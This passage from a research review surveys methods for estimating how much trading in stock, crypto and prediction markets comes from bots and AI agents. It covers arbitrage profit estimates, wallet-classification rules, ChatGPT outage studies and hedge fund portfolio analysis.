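Labels are the easiest to get, at least for regulators, who could combine algorithm identifiers with firms' answers about which algorithms use learned models. Public samples have serious flaws. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,505 accounts in which language models traded users' real money on a blockchain for 21 days. The labels are reliable, and the sample includes agents that lost money. But all the agents came from related systems, and they were poor at taking profits. About half of the positions that gained at least 3% at some point in the first day closed at a loss. A model fitted to these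 trades might learn to find clumsy agents and overlook skilled ones.

*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) describes a classifier of blockchain addresses with a category called "ai_agent", which has 10,007 examples on Ethereum. The category's largest contributors include programs that pass orders to exchanges and bots that profit from the order in which a blockchain processes transactions. Most of these could run on fixed rules, so a model trained on this category would find automation and might miss AI altogether.

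The main obstacle is linking a trader's label to its behaviour. HFT firms cannot slow down without losing the profits that depend on speed, and speed ties them to busy stocks and certain kinds of orders. That is probably why the same signals were useful in 2009 and 2017. A language model that trades slowly has no similar constraint. The agents that Barton and colleagues recorded made about 300,000 transactions, or roughly four a day each. At that rate, an agent's trades in a large US stock would look like anyone else's.

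Trading behavior also differs between language models. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran classic market experiments and found that trading decisions varied substantially between model families. In the simulations of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), price bubbles ranged from almost none with DeepSeek V3 to severe with Llama 3.1 70B. A detector fitted to one year's agents might therefore fail the next year, when operators switch to a newer model.

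Machine-learning models that trade fast, like those the AFM found at Dutch firms, leave the traces typical of high-frequency trading (HFT). An estimate of HFT therefore includes them but does not separate them from programs that follow fixed rules.

Small groups are also harder to measure. A typical error of 7 percentage points is tolerable for HFT, which takes liquidity in a third of the volume, but it would exceed the entire share of agents that did so in 2%. Averaging over thousands of stocks helps if the errors are random, but not if agents prefer the same volatile shares as, say, small investors, because the model would then consistently attribute one group's trading to the other.

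Operators would also have good reason to evade the model. The HFT firms in the 2009 data could not know that someone would train it on their trades, and slowing down to avoid detection would have cost them money. An AI operator with an edge wants to stay hidden, like the activist investors who bought when trading was busy, and can often change the size and timing of its orders cheaply. If someone published a detector for AI orders, the operator could run it on its own trades and adjust them until the detector no longer flagged them.

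Studies of web traffic suggest that AI trading agents are easier to detect for whoever receives their orders than for someone who sees only public market data. Osswald (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested software that websites use to tell humans from bots. One classifier with only those two categories misclassified 39.1% of AI agents as human. When Osswald added labelled agents as a third category, the classifiers identified them perfectly in a controlled test. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguished six web agents by features such as request timing and the technical details that a browser sends with each request.

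Neither result shows what happens when operators try to disguise their agents. But a broker has similar information about its customers' software, including when each request arrives and how the software connects. A stock exchange's public record includes none of this information.

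## Estimating hidden profits from public ledgers

On a public blockchain, anyone can add up what a wallet bought and sold over years, and sometimes what it earned. The record includes traders who would never answer a survey or advertise an agent, so the bias that distorts lists of declared agents is much weaker here. But the record doesn't show who or what chose each trade. It also covers only activity on the blockchain, and some of the most profitable traders do half their trading elsewhere.

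### Arbitrage with one visible half

Centralised crypto exchanges such as Binance hold customers' money and keep their trading records private. Decentralised exchanges are programs on a blockchain. Many, including Uniswap, hold a pool of two tokens and set the price by a formula based on how much of each is left, so the price changes only when somebody trades with the pool.

This allows arbitrage. Ethereum, the blockchain where much of this trading happens, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. If the price of its currency, ether, rises on Binance between blocks, the pool still sells ether at the old price. The first trader to buy from the pool can sell on Binance for more, though only the purchase is public. Specialist firms called block builders decide which transactions go into a block and in what order, and traders pay them tips for a place near the front.

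Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimated what traders earned this way from August 2023 to March 2025. To find the visible halves of these trades, they kept only transactions that passed six filters:

1. The trader sent the transaction privately, so it never appeared in Ethereum's public queue, where rivals could have seen it.
2. It includes the block's first trade in that direction in at least one pool, since the first trader gets the outdated price.
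3. It is not another known way of profiting from the order of transactions, such as arbitrage between two decentralised exchanges, and does not involve the forced sale of a borrower's assets.
4. It did not come from an auction in which traders bid to trade straight after a user's order.
5. It did not go through a program that ordinary users trade with.
6. It exchanges one token for another, both of which a large centralised exchange lists, and transfers no collectible tokens.

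The second and sixth filters describe what the arbitrage requires, and most of the others remove trades that look similar. The filters left 8.7 million transactions, and 23 traders accounted for 99% of their volume.

Earlier studies counted only transactions with a single token exchange, but some traders use several pools at once, so Wu and colleagues added up all the exchanges in each transaction. *Second Thoughts* (2026) cites an earlier count of more than 157,000 arbitrage trades from May to July 2023, or about 1,700 a day. Wu and colleagues found 5,000–6,000 a day in the following quarter. Growth may explain some of the difference, but including transactions with several exchanges probably explains part of it.

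### Putting a price on the other half

Wu and colleagues then had to value sales they could not see. Suppose a trader receives *x* units of token A from the pool and pays *y* units of token B. If P_A(*t*) and P_B(*t*) are the two tokens' dollar prices on Binance *t* seconds after the block's scheduled time, the estimated revenue is:

Revenue(*t*) = *x* × P_A(*t*) − *y* × P_B(*t*) − Binance's trading fee

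For example, a trader buys 10 ether from the pool for $30,000 and sells it on Binance at $3,003 per ether, for $30,030. Binance's lowest fee, 0.01725%, is about $5, which leaves revenue of $25. The trader might then pay $2 for Ethereum's compulsory fee and $16 as a tip to the block builder, for a final profit of $7.

The estimated revenue depends on *t*, the time at which the trader is assumed to sell. If ether was at $3,001 when the block appeared, $3,003 after 1.5 seconds and $3,002 after 5 seconds, the revenue would be $5, $25 or $15. Wu and colleagues calculated the revenue per dollar traded at 23 moments, from one second before the block's scheduled time to ten seconds after it. They took the median across all of a trader's transactions at each moment and assumed that the trader always sells when the median is highest. That was 0.5 seconds after the scheduled time for a trader called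 SCP and 1.5 seconds after it for Wintermute, a large crypto trading firm.

The reasoning is that prices tend to move in an informed trader's favour until the trader starts to sell, and the sales then push the price back. The data fit this fairly well. Traders' revenue from thinly traded tokens collapsed just after the peak, as it should if their own sales moved the price, while revenue from major tokens faded slowly. But nobody observed any sales on Binance, and several traders often chase the same price gap, so a fall in the price could come from a rival's sales.

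Four of the 23 traders had no clear peak, perhaps because they held on to their tokens, and Wu and colleagues left them out. They also dropped transactions that never earned enough to cover Ethereum's fee, since such low earnings suggested that the trader was only rebalancing its holdings.

The other 19 traders earned an estimated $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades worth $241.7 billion, or about 10 cents per $100 traded. Three of them earned about three quarters of that profit. Wu and colleagues gave most traders nicknames, such as Kayle, because only their blockchain addresses are public.

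| Trader | Estimated revenue after Ethereum's fee | Tips to block builders | Left for the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million |
| Kayle | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million |
| The other 16 | $63.0 million | $23.2 million | $39.8 million |
| All 19 | $233.8 million | $143.7 million | $90.1 million |

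Of the $233.8 million the traders took out of the pools, only about $90 million was left after tips, and the three largest traders kept 56% of that remainder. The difference matters for the footprint because the $90 million is closer to what the traders earned.

For two traders, even the second figure is misleading. SCP belongs to the same business as the block builder beaverbuild, and Wintermute has the same relationship with the builder rsync. A tip from SCP to beaverbuild therefore stays within the business. Beaverbuild made $66.7 million as a builder in the same period, partly from other traders' tips, and SCP's trades in its blocks made another $11.1 million. SCP's trading address alone would show $13.7 million in profit, when the whole business may have made more than $77 million.

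The estimate is too high for the trades it includes because it assumes that traders sell at the best typical moment without moving the price against themselves. But the filters probably miss some arbitrage, which would lower the estimate.

### A second estimate that finds more arbitrage

*Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) models how much arbitrage a pool should attract, given how prices move elsewhere, and compares the result with the amount that filters find.

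In their model, the price on centralised exchanges makes small random moves and occasional jumps. The pool charges a fee of 0.3%, so a price gap of 0.1% is not worth closing. When the gap exceeds the fee plus the cost of trading on the other exchange, an arbitrage trader usually trades until the gap shrinks to that total. Older models left out the jumps, which create the best opportunities. On 9 December 2024, for example, ether rose 2.8% in one second, from $3,542 to $3,640.

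The table shows daily averages for one large Uniswap pool from 13 to 29 September 2025.

| Estimate | Trades | Volume | Share of the pool's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trading in the pool | 4,631 | $6.4 million | 100% |
| Arbitrage, by filters like those above | 737 | $2.0 million | 31% |
| Arbitrage, by a model without jumps | 161 | $0.4 million | 6% |
| Arbitrage, by the model with jumps | 507 | $3.7 million | 58% |

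The model with jumps gives nearly twice the volume that the filters find. Ladóczki and colleagues suggest that the filters are too strict and that hidden arbitrage traders account for much of the remaining volume. The filters exclude arbitrage trades that come second in a block or go through the public queue.

But the model probably overstates arbitrage, because it leaves out ordinary traders. If a user who just wants ether buys when the pool's price is too low, that purchase closes part of the gap, and the model counts it as arbitrage. The estimated arbitrage volume also depends heavily on the assumed cost of trading on the centralised exchange, which nobody knows exactly. As a check, Ladóczki and colleagues looked at the price gap just before each actual trade and concluded that arbitrage made up about half the volume. This check can also count ordinary trades as arbitrage, since ordinary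 users also buy when the price is good.

For this pool, 31% seems a reasonable low estimate and 58% a reasonable high one. Doubling the $233.8 million would be a mistake because the new estimate covers one pool for 17 days, six months after the earlier data end, and arbitrage may be easier to miss in some pools than in others.

The model finds fewer trades than the filters, despite the larger volume, because it assumes one trader closes each gap. In practice, several traders with slightly different prices may each close part of a gap.

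### When the odds don't add up to a dollar

Polymarket offers a simpler kind of arbitrage, in which both halves of the trade are often recorded on the same ledger. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. A YES contract on a candidate pays $1 if that candidate wins, so one contract on each candidate pays $1 in total. If the contracts cost 45, 30 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and make 5 cents whoever wins.

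A trader can also profit when the total is above $1. If the YES contracts cost 50, 35 and 21 cents, they add up to $1.06. The matching NO contracts, which pay $1 if the candidate loses, should cost about 50, 65 and 79 cents, or $1.94 together. Two of the three candidates must lose, so a trader who buys all three NO contracts receives $2 and makes 6 cents.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for traders who had done this in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped each wallet's trades within windows of about an hour, counted the complete sets of contracts it had collected, and subtracted the cost of those sets from their payout. If a wallet bought 1,000 YES contracts and 800 NO contracts on the same question, they counted 800 complete sets.

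They found about $39.6 million in profit. Roughly $10.6 million came from YES and NO contracts on a single question, and $29 million from markets with several outcomes, mostly from buying NO. Less than $0.1 million came from logically linked markets, such as one on who wins an election and another on the margin of victory. The most profitable wallet made $2 million in 4,049 transactions. The top ten made $8.2 million, or 21% of the total, so profits were much less concentrated than in the arbitrage on Ethereum, assuming each wallet has a different owner.

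Because the window is an hour long, the figure includes some profits that came from luck. A trader might buy YES at 40 cents as an ordinary bet, see the price rise and buy NO at 50 cents 45 minutes later. The two contracts cost 90 cents, so the profit is now certain, but the trader was betting for the first 45 minutes. The method also misses anyone who buys YES with one wallet and NO with another, and it misses arbitrage between Polymarket and Kalshi because Kalshi's accounts are private.

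Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, reports in *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) that the platform collected about $346 million in fees from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. Fees now make small price gaps less profitable, so the $39.6 million is a poor guide to current earnings.

### Which wallets are bots?

In April 2026 Bloomberg News published *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, an analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino of all the Polymarket wallets active since the beginning of 2025, about 2 million. They used a rule devised by the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, which labels a wallet a bot if it made at least 50 trades on an average active day or at least 1,000 trades over the whole period.

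Bots on Polymarket were 5% of wallets and accounted for 75% of trading volume, according to PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*. Together they made $131 million, and everyone else lost about the same amount. Most of the gains went to 823 wallets that made more than $100,000 each, while most bots lost money. Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots but bought late, at bad prices.

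The rule could easily include keen sports bettors who trade by hand, since a thousand trades in 16 months is about two a day. It also selects wallets for trading a lot, so they almost inevitably account for much of the trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) ranks 3.1 million wallets by the amount traded, without trying to find bots, and finds that the top 1% account for 79.2% of the total, more than Bloomberg's 5% do.

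Bitquery used a stricter rule, counting a wallet as machine-run only if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and the median gap between its orders that month was under a minute. Bitquery timed orders because a large resting order can keep trading while its owner sleeps. When it timed completed trades instead, it flagged more wallets, which together had a larger share of the money.

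| Rule | Period | Share of wallets | Share of money traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many trades (Silverman and colleagues) | January 2025 – April 2026 | 5% | 75% |
| Orders around the clock (Bitquery) | September 2025 – August 2026 | 0.5% | 28% |
| Trades around the clock (Bitquery) | September 2025 – August 2026 | 0.7% | 44% |
| Largest traders, whether bots or not (Hosseinzadeh and colleagues) | November 2022 – August 2026 | 1% | 79% |

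The wallets that placed orders around the clock made 63% of all trades but only 28% of the money traded. Their share of the money rose from about 16% in September 2025 to about 31% in August 2026. In that last month, trades with a machine on at least one side made up 49% of the money traded. If the 31% counts each side of a trade separately, trades between two machines made up about 13%.

The two analyses also disagree about profits. Bitquery examined markets that opened and closed between 11 and 19 August 2026 and found that machine-run wallets lost about $0.5 million before fees and $2.8 million after them. The sample covers only nine days and excludes bets on distant events. But most of Bloomberg's data predates the fees, which may have eliminated much of what bots used to earn.

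Fake trading makes any estimate of a group's share of volume less certain. *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts to look active, averaged 25% of Polymarket's volume over three years. If wash trading was also 25% of volume in the period Bloomberg covered, and bots did all of it, their 75% of total volume would be 67% of genuine volume.

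None of these rules detects AI, since a program without AI can also check whether three prices add up to a dollar or make a market all night. They can also miss AI agents. At the roughly four transactions a day that Barton and colleagues recorded for language-model agents, Bitquery's rule would class a wallet as human, while Bloomberg's would label it a bot after about eight months. The share of trading attributed to bots is therefore not an upper limit on the share by AI agents.

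### Wallets are not people

Both rules count wallets, but *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

An operator with many wallets makes a market look less concentrated than it is. If the ten most profitable wallets in the arbitrage study belonged to three operators, the top three would have made 21% of the profits instead of 11%. Using several wallets can also create the appearance of skill. If an operator buys $10,000 of YES at 50 cents with one wallet and $10,000 of NO at 50 cents with another, one wallet gains $10,000 and the other loses $10,000. The operator has made nothing, but a list of successful wallets will include the winning one.

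Trading patterns can reveal some of these links, though not reliably. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tried to remove wash traders using an index of how concentrated a wallet's trading was among its partners. The index is 1 for a wallet that trades with only one other wallet, 0.5 if it splits its trading evenly between two, and 0.1 if it splits it evenly among ten. Excluding buyers with an index of 0.5 or more removed 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money, far less than the Columbia estimate. This filter would miss an operator who rotates trades evenly among ten wallets.

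Tracing funds often fails to identify a wallet's operator, too. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, a report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, notes that the trail from a Polymarket wallet often ends at a company that holds funds for thousands of customers. Going further requires the power to demand the company's records, so regulators are much better placed than researchers to identify the operator, provided the company is within their jurisdiction.

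Operators can read these studies too and adjust their bots to avoid detection. A bot that pauses from 4 to 5 every morning will never meet Bitquery's 24-hour condition, and it may lose very little money by pausing. A program that makes 3,000 trades a year could spread them across four wallets and stay below both of Bloomberg's limits. Ethereum arbitrage traders, like HFT firms, have less room to adapt because they make money partly by being first in the block and keeping their transactions out of the public queue.

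### Skill that looks like luck

An arbitrage profit is visible as soon as the trades are complete. If a trader pays 95 cents for contracts that must pay $1, that one example is enough to show a gain of 5 cents. A directional bet, which pays only if a forecast is right, gives much weaker evidence.

Suppose an AI agent buys contracts at 50 cents when the true chance is 55%. This is a large edge, averaging 10 cents of profit per dollar bet, but each bet either doubles the money or loses it all. After 400 independent $1 bets, the agent's expected profit is $40. A trader with no edge would make at least that much about one time in 40, so among 100,000 such traders, about 2,500 would do that well by luck. After 2,500 bets, the agent's expected profit is $250, and a trader with no edge would make at least that much about one time in 3 million.

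Few wallets have such long records, so researchers use looser criteria. To find skilled Polymarket wallets, Jia and Sun first selected those that had bet on at least 20 events in a category over 180 days, won at least 65% of the time and made money. A trader who buys 20 contracts at random, each fairly priced at 50 cents, has about a 13% chance of winning at least 13, or 65%. Further conditions, including a similar test over the latest 90 days, remove some of the lucky traders, but Jia and Sun say that passing them all does not prove skill.

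Linked events make luck even harder to rule out. Somebody who bets on the same party in 20 closely related election markets may win or lose nearly all of them together, so 20 wins may be closer to one success. When a statistical test ignored such links in Jia and Sun's simulations, 12.5–39.4% of the wallets it identified as skilled had no skill. The proportion was 0.4–0.6% when the test accounted for the links correctly. In real markets, researchers have to guess which events are linked.

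Past success predicts future success a little. Among 1,088 promising wallets, those that had made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next, but much of this effect came from wallets with no gain or loss. Without them, a model based on past results ranked a profitable wallet above an unprofitable one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of all profits, and that performance persisted modestly from month to month. They warn that the persistence may come from how the sample was selected.

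Selection also affects ACDC's search for insiders. ACDC looks for wallets that bet on few topics and won more than 75% of their large bets on unlikely outcomes, then reports that these wallets earned the highest returns. That result was almost inevitable because the wallets were chosen partly for winning. The order of trading is better evidence that they are insiders, since they consistently bet first around major military events, and large traders and bots followed.

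*Whether Is Not When* (2026) estimates how many traders have real skill at predicting when an event will happen, as opposed to whether it will. Of 13,241 accounts with enough bets on timing, 7.8% had statistically significant profits. About 5% would by luck alone, so the study estimates that only 1.4–3.8% of accounts had true skill. Among accounts with more bets, the estimate rises to 7.0–10.7%. Almost no accounts appeared to have skill at predicting whether an event would happen.

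Some of the timing skill seems to last. Of the accounts that stood out in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% also stood out in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others. The most successful accounts were larger than the rest and mostly used resting orders, so part of their profit may have come from trading patiently at good prices rather than from forecasting.

An AI agent that forecasts well can therefore trade in public for a long time before anyone can distinguish it from a lucky gambler, and its operator can prolong this period by splitting its bets across wallets. If the agent in the example spread its 2,500 bets over 25 wallets, each would have an expected profit of $10 on 100 bets. Nearly one in five traders with no edge would make at least that much on the same number of bets.

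## Inferring AI use from outages, bans and portfolios

An operator can disguise its agent's orders, but if the agent depends on a commercial AI service, the orders stop when the service fails. Researchers can therefore measure AI's role in a market without identifying any trader. If ChatGPT goes down for a reason unrelated to markets, and trading falls 5% below its usual level, then roughly 5% of trading depended on ChatGPT. Researchers have used this method on outages of a few hours and on a month-long ban in Italy. In a related method, they look for traces of a language model in the holdings that hedge funds disclose.

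### Comparing a stock with itself

Volume differs between stocks and changes through the day, so researchers compare each stock with itself at the same time on other days. Suppose a stock normally trades 10,000 shares between 10:30 and 10:35 but only 9,300 in that slot during an outage. If other known factors would have reduced volume to 9,800, the outage accounts for the remaining drop of 500 shares, or 5% of normal volume.

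With many stocks and several outages, a regression does the same job:

Volume(*i*, *t*, *p*) = β × Outage(*t*, *p*) + γ × Controls(*i*, *t*) + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*e*, *p*) + error

*i* is the stock, *t* the day and *p* a five-minute slot. Outage is 1 if ChatGPT was down in that slot and 0 on the comparison days. *a*(*i*) captures the stock's usual volume, and *b*(*e*, *p*) captures the usual volume in that slot around outage *e*. The controls include the stock's recent returns and the company's size. β is the average change in volume associated with an outage.

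β measures the effect of losing ChatGPT only if the cause of the outage is unrelated to trading and no other service that traders use fails at the same time. If dramatic news sends millions of people to ChatGPT and overloads it, the same news will raise trading volume, and the fall in volume from the outage will look too small. A fault at a cloud company might also take down ChatGPT and a broker's app together.

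Estimating the share of trading that depends on AI from that effect also requires assuming that users do not switch to another service or trade without one, and that their absence does not change how everybody else trades.

### Volume without ChatGPT

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading volume in US shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they used eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. They also checked news reports for other services that failed at the same times.

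The size of the fall is uncertain. Chong puts it at about 10% of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at about 6%, although both articles come from the researchers' own university. Chong cites earlier research in which stock turnover fell 3–7% on the first full day of a power cut that affected 0.5% of US electricity customers. By this comparison, a few hours without a chatbot less than a year old reduced trading about as much as a large power cut. That is a surprisingly big effect, and with only eight outages, chance could have strongly affected the estimate.

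Trading volume dropped about 30 minutes after a ChatGPT outage began. An agent that consulted ChatGPT before every order would have stopped within seconds, so the missing traders were probably people who read its summaries and then placed their own orders. The drop was also larger for companies with news that day and for shares whose institutional owners trade often. If AI agents that run on commercial models become common, volume should start to drop in the first minute of an outage, and that early drop would be a better estimate of trading by agents than the average drop.

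The average drop over the whole outage also understates the drop after the delay. If volume falls by an average of 6% over a two-hour outage but not at all in the first half hour, it falls by an average of 8% over the other 90 minutes.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) looks only at small investors, identifying their trades in public data with a published algorithm. It compares 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same five-minute slots on the previous five trading days. During the outages, small investors' volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The results held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no effect.

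The 5.6% estimate is imprecise, since the published statistics imply a 95% range of about 1% to 10%. The sample also leaves out stocks that few small investors trade, so the result does not apply to the whole market.

It is harder to explain why two of the study's measures of investor disagreement, both forms of abnormal turnover, rose during outages. Total trading in these stocks may therefore have held up better than small investors' trading did. That seems at odds with the fall in total volume that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two studies cover different outages and stocks.

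Both studies found that price impact also fell, by 15% in He's data. In Kyle's model, each share ordered moves the price less when fewer orders come from informed traders, so the missing ChatGPT users may have been better informed than average. But other changes in who was trading could also have lowered price impact.

All of this evidence covers 2023 and 2024, before US brokers began letting customers connect agents to their accounts. It mostly concerns people who enter orders themselves on a chatbot's advice, not AI trading agents.

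### What a 5% fall can mean

Suppose that volume falls by 5% in an outage because half of ChatGPT's users stop trading, while the other half switch to another service and carry on as usual. The users who stopped account for 5% of volume, so all the users together account for about 10%. In general:

Dependence on AI = fall in volume ÷ (1 − share of users who switch)

| Share of users who switch | Dependence implied by a 5% fall |
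|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% |

When most users can switch, the estimate becomes very sensitive to the share who do. If that share is known only to be between 75% and 90%, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

Some users will also trade on their own judgement until the service returns. If half of the users switch to another AI service and half of the rest trade anyway, only a quarter stop, and a 5% fall in volume implies that users account for 20% of it. Whether that 20% depends on AI is partly a matter of definition, because a quarter of it would go ahead without any AI.

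But another adjustment lowers the estimate. If each lost trade had a ChatGPT user on only one side, the users who stopped trading accounted for 2.5% of all trade sides. One missing order can also remove more than one trade, because a market maker who sells to an investor often buys the shares back from someone else.

He acknowledges that switching probably makes the estimates too low. Cheng Qiang, a co-author of the earlier study, told Lee that big financial institutions usually have several AI tools, so the failure of one matters less to them.

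Outages that hit several providers at once would help in inferring AI use. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic on outages from March 2023 to November 2025 of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of language-model use. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several.

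If a ChatGPT failure reduced volume by 5% and a joint failure reduced it by 8%, the extra three percentage points would come from people who switch services when ChatGPT fails and people who only use the other two. A researcher could not tell these groups apart, but the 8% would be a better estimate of total dependence. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic study daily returns after news instead of volume, so they can test how quickly prices absorb news but not estimate the share of trading that depends on AI.

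In the 2024 working paper that preceded their article, Cheng, Lin and Zhao also used outages to rank companies by how much AI-assisted trading they attract, based on how much each company's trading volume changed. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* builds a similar measure of each company's exposure to ChatGPT. Such rankings are more robust than a market-wide total because they hold even when traders switch to another AI tool during an outage, as long as traders in different companies' shares switch equally often.

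### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied the ban as a natural experiment.

Italian companies whose work language models could do or speed up lost about 9% of their value during the ChatGPT ban, relative to less exposed companies. This figure is weak evidence about trading because it reflects what investors thought the companies would lose. The shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may also have feared stricter regulation.

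The evidence on analysts is more useful here. Bertomeu and colleagues identified analysts working in Italy by their office phone numbers and compared them with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies. Both groups had the same news, but the analysts in Italy, who had lost ChatGPT, issued fewer forecasts. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises a later version of the study, the effects were strongest for analysts with technical training and for those whose earlier writing suggested heavy use of AI.

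Spreads on Italian shares widened during the ban, especially for companies with few institutional or foreign investors, but spreads narrowed during the ChatGPT outages, by 2.5% in He's data. One possible reason is that a short outage removes some of the better-informed traders everywhere, while the ban handicapped local investors and left foreign ones with full access. The effect on spreads may depend as much on who loses access as on how many people do.

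The ban was also easy to get around. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a study which found that programmers' output in Italy recovered after a few days, as searches for tools that disguise a user's location increased. They argue that employees of listed companies were less free to use such tools. An operator whose profits depended on ChatGPT would presumably have been among the first to get around the ban, so it is better evidence about casual users than about determined ones.

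### Bots that trade through an outage

An AI service can be essential to a trader even if its outages don't change trading volume. Wenbin Wu's *AIDA* (2026) matches a registry of AI outages with more than 5 million trades by 8,516 Ethereum addresses. Crypto traders often store part of their trading program on the blockchain as a contract, and each new contract leaves a public record, so Wu could see when operators released new software as well as when they traded.

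On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of addresses that released a new trading contract fell by a third. It was again about a third below normal two days later, then rebounded on the third day as operators finished the delayed work. Arbitrage by existing bots did not change. The number of new contracts unrelated to trading did not change either, which makes a general slowdown unlikely. It is unclear why the outage did not delay those contracts too.

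The bots kept trading because their operators use AI to write the software in advance. Calling a language model in the cloud for each decision would be too slow, since a request takes several seconds and competing bots decide in milliseconds.

This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to count AI trading agents. If a language model rewrites a bot's rules every night and then fails for two hours in the afternoon, the bot's volume will not fall. Trading can also continue because people have learned from the AI. Wu cites a study of customer-support staff who kept working faster during outages of an assistant they had used for months.

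A blockchain does not record which AI service an operator uses, but repeated outages could reveal it. Suppose an account trades in half of all two-hour periods and outages come at random times. The chance that it happens to be idle during all of ten outages is one in 1,024, and for 20 outages about one in a million. An account that was idle every time would probably be running on the service that failed. Regulators have the account-level records to run this test for shares, and anyone could try it on a public ledger. It would find only agents whose operators have no backup.

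### Traces of a language model in fund portfolios

Hedge funds' quarterly reports offer evidence of a different kind. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, estimated how closely each fund's trades track what ChatGPT extracts from public documents. Their data run from 2016 to September 2024, and the method has four steps:

1. They gave ChatGPT the transcript of each company's earnings call, in which managers discuss results with investors. They asked 14 questions, such as how the company expects its revenue to change over the next quarter, and ChatGPT scored each answer from −1 to 1.
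2. For each fund and quarter, they ran a regression to explain the percentage change in each holding from five ordinary variables, including the company's size, its profitability and changes in analysts' recommendations.
3. They ran the regression again with the 14 scores added.
4. They subtracted the first regression's R², which is the fraction of variation it explains, from the second's. They call the difference the fund's reliance on generative AI.

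If the ordinary variables explain 10% of the variation in a fund's position changes and adding the 14 scores raises this to 36%, the fund's reliance is the difference, 0.26, which is also the sample average. Adding any 14 variables to a regression raises R², so this average does not mean that AI drives a quarter of the average fund's trading. Fourteen columns of random numbers would raise R² by about 0.23 for a fund that changed 60 positions and by less than 0.03 for a fund that changed 500.

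Sheng and colleagues therefore count a fund as an adopter only if the scores pass a statistical test:

*F* = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 14] / [RSS₂ / (*n* − 20)]

RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the variation that the two regressions leave unexplained, *n* is the number of positions, and 20 is the number of coefficients in the larger regression. In the example, *F* is about 1.2 for the fund with 60 positions, below the roughly 2.6 required to pass at the 1% level. For the fund with 500 positions, *F* is about 14, and it passes easily.

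The test is much harder to pass for funds that hold fewer stocks. A fund with 60 positions would need a reliance of about 0.43, while one with 500 would need only about 0.05. An earlier version of the paper found that larger funds were more likely to adopt AI early. This may be partly because larger funds tend to hold more stocks, which makes the test easier to pass.

Before 2021, about 3% of funds passed the test, although hardly any could have used a language model. Chance accounts for one of those three percentage points, and Sheng and colleagues attribute the other two to funds whose strategies happened to resemble ChatGPT's scores. After subtracting those two points, they estimate that 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI by the end of 2022, more than 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. Their survey of 33 funds produced similar figures.

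The rise is the best evidence for the method, since a coincidental resemblance should not have become 20 times as common in three years. But the estimates for particular years are fragile. The January 2025 version by Sheng and colleagues gave 18% for 2023, less than half the later figure, from data that ended that June. ChatGPT was also not released until 30 November 2022, so most of the 21% would have had to use the underlying model through OpenAI's API.

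### What adopters earn

Sheng and colleagues found that an increase in reliance on AI from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with an extra 2–4% a year in risk-adjusted returns after mid-2022. An earlier version of the paper reported 3–5%. For a fund with $1 billion in US shares, 3% is $30 million a year. Other asset managers, such as mutual funds, showed no consistent gain.

These returns cover only the shares listed in funds' quarterly reports, so they leave out trades within the quarter, which may earn an AI agent most of its money.

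Part of the link with reliance could also come from how the score is calculated. Funds with few positions have high reliance scores whether or not they use AI, and the regressions do not control for the number of positions. If concentrated portfolios did well after 2022 for some other reason, the method would wrongly attribute their performance to AI. Sheng and colleagues got similar results when they compared early adopters, identified partly by the *F*-test, with other funds, which makes this explanation less likely.

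They also found that trades in line with the AI signals earned 2.57% a quarter, while other trades earned 0.35%. But the "signal" for each trade comes from a regression on the fund's own trades. It is the direction the scores would lead that fund to trade, given its habits, and not advice that ChatGPT gave anyone.

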